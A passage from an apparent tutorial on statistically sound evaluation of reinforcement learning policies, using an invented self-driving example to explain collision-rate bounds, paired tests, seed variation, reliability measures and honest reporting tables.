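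The bound also usually rules out cars that only just meet the limit. The mixture that uses Fast on a quarter of trips has a collision rate of exactly 2%, so it fails this test about 99% of the time. A mixture that uses Fast on only one trip in 20 has a rate of 1.2%, passes about 86% of the time, and makes 8.1 units of progress.

Step 2 needs some care because the measurements are uncertain. A retrained Medium with 7.8 units of progress and 1.2% collisions looks dominated by the original, but it would take about 43,000 trips per car to tell 1.2% from the original's 1%. Discarding the retrained car loses little, because it is slower and at best slightly safer. When the possible loss is larger, the engineer should keep both cars and test them further.

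*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) follows a similar procedure. It compares each candidate with a reference policy on fresh scenarios, adjusts the confidence bounds for the number of candidates, and picks the passing policy that communicates least. With 25 candidates and 3,000 scenarios, even a candidate that matches the reference in every scenario gets a lower bound of −0.23 percentage points on the difference in success rate.

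### How many trips separate two cars

To compare two collision rates p₁ and p₂ on separate trips, each car needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trips. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test. The formula uses a normal approximation, so an exact test may need a few more trips.

| Comparison | True difference | Trips per car |
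|---|---|---|
| Fast and Medium, average return at c = 50 | 0 | No number is enough |
| Fast and Medium, collision rate | 5% against 1% | About 280 |
| Medium and Cautious, collision rate | 1% against 0.1% | About 1,060 |

More trips cannot help in the top row because there is no difference to find. A test at the 5% level will still show a significant difference in about 5% of experiments, however many trips they include, and Fast will look better in about half of those.

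The opposite mistake is to treat a difference that is not statistically significant as evidence that two cars are equally safe. With 100 trips each, the test misses the difference between Fast's and Medium's collision rates about three times in five. Small robot experiments have the same problem. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may differ only by chance.

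### Shared scenarios and paired tests

If both cars drive the same routes in the same traffic, neither can look better because it had easier trips, and the engineer can compare the outcomes scenario by scenario. McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, in which exactly one car crashes, because scenarios in which both cars crash or neither does give no information about which is safer. If the cars are equally safe, each is equally likely to be the one that crashes in a discordant pair.

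Suppose Medium crashes in ten of 1,000 shared scenarios and Cautious crashes in just one, which is among those ten. That leaves nine discordant pairs, in which only Medium crashed. If the cars were equally safe, the same car would crash in all nine with probability 2/2⁹, or 0.4%. Treating the results as 2,000 unrelated trips gives weaker evidence of a difference, with a p-value of about 1.1%.

The number of shared scenarios needed is about

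n = 7.85 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where d is the share of scenarios that produce a discordant pair. If Medium crashes only where Fast also crashes, d is 4% and about 190 scenarios are enough to tell them apart. If their crashes are unrelated, d is 5.9% and the answer is 280 again, so pairing saves nothing. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, gives 57 matched pairs for detecting a 20-point difference in success rates.

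In a simulator, using the same random seed for each policy may not produce matching scenarios. If one car brakes earlier, the program may draw its random numbers in a different order and change the rest of the traffic. Giving each vehicle its own stream of random numbers reduces this problem. With real robots, people have to match the scenarios themselves. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a protocol in which they line up the starting positions with image overlays and run the policies blind, alternating between them within one session. Someone who did not write the success criteria scores the trials.

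*NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which language models design neutron instruments, reports the number of discordant pairs with each p-value so readers can see how few episodes may decide a result. Its statistical appendix also advises treating only p-values below 0.001 as confirmed findings, because the paper contains more than a dozen tests.

Looking at the results after every pair and stopping at the first significant difference produces too many false alarms. A sequential test avoids this by setting the stopping rules in advance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one called STEP for comparing the success rates of two robot policies. In simulations with a planned total of 2,000 trials, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential testing made 25% to 35% of the trials unnecessary. This matters most on hardware, where each trial takes a person's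 time.

### One policy or a training method

The procedure so far evaluates one saved network. A company that plans to retrain its car every month also needs to know how often the training method produces a network that passes. Measuring that requires more training runs rather than more trips with the same network.

Suppose the engineer retrains Medium with eight new seeds and gets collision rates of 0.7%, 0.8%, 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.0%, 1.1%, 2.5% and 6.0%. Six of the cars are below the 2% ceiling, and the owner may use any of them that passes its own test. But the method is unreliable, because a quarter of its runs produce a car that is too dangerous.

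Even a perfect record over a few runs is limited evidence. If all eight runs had succeeded, the 95% Wilson interval for the chance that a new run succeeds would start at 68%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds, and if all 50 runs succeeded, the interval would start at 92.9%.

How to divide the computing budget between runs and test trips depends on the source of the variation. For a method with an average collision rate of 1%, the variance of the measured average is about

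σ²/N + 0.01 × 0.99/(Nn)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rates between runs, N is the number of runs and n is the number of test trips per run. If σ is 0.5 percentage points, ten runs with 1,000 trips each give a standard error of 0.19 points. Doubling the trips lowers it to 0.17, while doubling the runs lowers it to 0.13.

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured these sources of variation for agents that must pick up a red ball in a small grid world within 32 steps. He compared a network with a memory to one without, using the same 30 seeds for both. On average, the network with a memory succeeded in 84.0% of episodes and the other in 58.9%. He estimated that detecting a true difference of 20 percentage points would require 3 paired seeds, 10 points would require 11, and 5 points would require 43. Testing every network three times would reduce the last number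 only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation came from real differences between seeds.

A yes-or-no verdict on whether a network had learned the task was much noisier. Retesting the same saved networks changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 networks with a memory. Counts such as "six of eight runs passed" therefore need a long test of each run.

Enough seeds can establish that one method beats another, but finding out why requires changing one component at a time. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, a larger network without a memory succeeded in 65.1% of episodes on new maps, but in 91.7% when its input included the number of steps taken so far. The network with a memory succeeded in 95.0%. Most of its advantage apparently came from tracking elapsed time, which matters when episodes have a time limit.

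### Measures of reliability

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan et al., 2020) proposed standard measures for this kind of comparison. The measures separate the spread of ordinary results from the risk of very bad ones.

| Source of variation | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time within a training run | Interquartile range of the changes between evaluations | CVaR of those changes, and CVaR of the drop from the best score so far |
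| Training runs | Interquartile range of the runs' scores | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Episodes of a finished policy | Interquartile range of returns | CVaR of returns |

For the eight retrained cars, the risk across runs could be the average collision rate of the worst quarter, which is 4.25%.

Chan and colleagues found that good typical performance did not guarantee reliability. On simulated robot tasks, the algorithms SAC and TD3 had similar median performance during training, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. After training, both did relatively poorly on the reliability measures. On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had better median performance than IQN but did worse on many reliability measures.

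In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues examined how researchers summarise results over many tasks. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to imitate published experiments, most of which used 3 or 5 runs. The median score varied so much between samples that a reliable estimate would have required 50 to 100 runs.

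"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean instead of the median. This measure pools the runs from all tasks, drops the best and worst quarters, and averages the rest. Extreme runs therefore have little influence, and the result varies less than the median. The paper estimates uncertainty with a bootstrap that redraws runs separately within each task. The resulting intervals were accurate with ten runs per task but too narrow with three.

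They also recommended performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. Unlike a single average, a profile shows how scores vary across runs. For the eight retrained cars, a safety profile would show that only 75% of runs stay below a 2% collision rate.

The interquartile mean has since become common. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it with nine seeds, dropping the two best and the two worst. But in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tanaka and Mahmood object that researchers often report an interval around this mean and neglect the differences between runs. In 100 runs of the PPO algorithm on the pendulum-swingup task, about 30% failed, and even a range of one standard deviation either side of the average excluded the failed runs. Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the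 distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of possible scores.

Dropping extreme runs is often sensible when comparing algorithms, since one lucky or broken run should not decide which method is better, but it is the wrong choice for deciding whether a car is safe. The interquartile mean of the eight collision rates is 1.0%, and it would still be 1.0% if the two worst cars crashed on 25% and 60% of their trips. Using the interquartile mean on the returns of individual trips would be even worse. Fast would score 10 and Medium 8, because the calculation drops the quarter of trips that contains every crash. Agarwal and colleagues proposed the measure for scores of whole training runs, not for single episodes. Tanaka and Mahmood's range has a milder version of this weakness, since it leaves out the worst 5% of runs.

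### Choices made after seeing the results

As the previous section showed, the checkpoint (saved version of a network) with the fewest test collisions looks safer than it is. If 20 checkpoints all have a true collision rate of 1% and each makes 500 test trips, the lowest measured rate averages only 0.28%.

The same bias has distorted comparisons between algorithms. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the published scores for an algorithm called CURL were calculated by a method that involved taking a maximum, while earlier scores for a rival, DER, measured performance at the end of training. CURL appeared to be better, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in CURL's way, DER did far better than CURL's published results.

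Fresh test episodes remove this bias. Reveron-Fonseca selected checkpoints on one set of maps and measured them on 64 new ones, which he opened only after settling the main analysis. An engineer who adjusts the car after seeing the final test results needs another new test set.

Returns are also misleading when the reward weights differ. Suppose one team trains Fast with c = 20 and reports an average return of 9, while another trains Medium with c = 100 and reports 7. Fast leads 9 to 7.8 when both cars are scored at c = 20, but Medium leads 7 to 5 when both are scored at c = 100. Publishing progress and collisions separately lets readers calculate all returns with the same weights. The spread between runs also depends on the weights, because doubling all of them doubles the interquartile range of the returns. Studies that compare the reliability of different reward functions, such as *Beyond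 Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*, therefore need a common scale.

Choosing the risk measure afterwards gives even more freedom. Someone who wants to promote Fast could report its average return at c = 45 or its CVaR at the 1% level, since Fast beats Medium on both. Chan and colleagues used few adjustable settings in their measures to limit such "researcher degrees of freedom". The engineer should write down the measure, the size of the tail, the weights and the limits before the final test. Other measures can be worth reporting if the engineer labels them as later additions.

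### A reporting table

The next table reports the test of 3,000 trips per car. The results for retrained cars are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Entry | Fast | Brisk | Medium | Cautious | Parked | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress per trip | 10 | 8.8 | 8 | 6 | 0 | Whether the car does its job |
| Collisions in 3,000 fresh trips | 150 | 90 | 30 | 3 | 0 | Lets readers calculate their own bounds |
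| Collision rate, 95% interval | 4.3–5.8% | 2.4–3.7% | 0.7–1.4% | 0.03–0.29% | 0–0.13% | How uncertain the rate is |
| Average return at c = 50 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 5.95 | 0 | Comparison with the training objective |
| Average return of the worst 5% of trips, c = 50 | −40 (−40 to −33) | −21 (−28 to −16) | −2 (−6 to 1) | 5 (3 to 6) | 0 (−1 to 0) | How bad the worst trips are |
| Retrained cars below 2% collisions | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | – | Whether the training method is reliable |

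The interval for the tail comes from the interval for the collision rate, as in the previous section. If collisions differed in severity, this row should show the tail of a severity cost instead.

Readers also need the reward weights, the software version, and the conditions and definitions from the test procedure. The engineer should state how many checkpoints and settings they tried and which episodes they used to choose among them. For paired comparisons, they should report the number of discordant pairs, because readers cannot work it out from the totals.

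### What recent benchmarks report

Many recent papers report only part of this information. BehaviorBench, the driving benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, tests every planner on the same 1,000 scenarios per set and against eight kinds of traffic, which makes paired comparisons possible. However, its main results table gives average scores without intervals. In one column, a PPO policy scores 59.53 and a hybrid planner 59.37. With 1,000 scenarios, the standard error of each score could be as large as 1.5 points, so the 0.16-point gap is little evidence that the PPO policy is better. The average also doesn't distinguish a dangerous planner from one that gets stuck, because a scenario scores zero whether the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal.

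Evaluations in Safety-Gymnasium commonly report average return and average cost. Tetteh and Fleming add the number of training runs and the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. Reporting all four would be a useful minimum for other safety benchmarks.

In robotics, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that The Colosseum, a benchmark with hundreds of test sets, used one training seed and one evaluation seed per method and reported no intervals. Textbook advice is already stricter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends keeping final test results separate from training curves and adding worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks.
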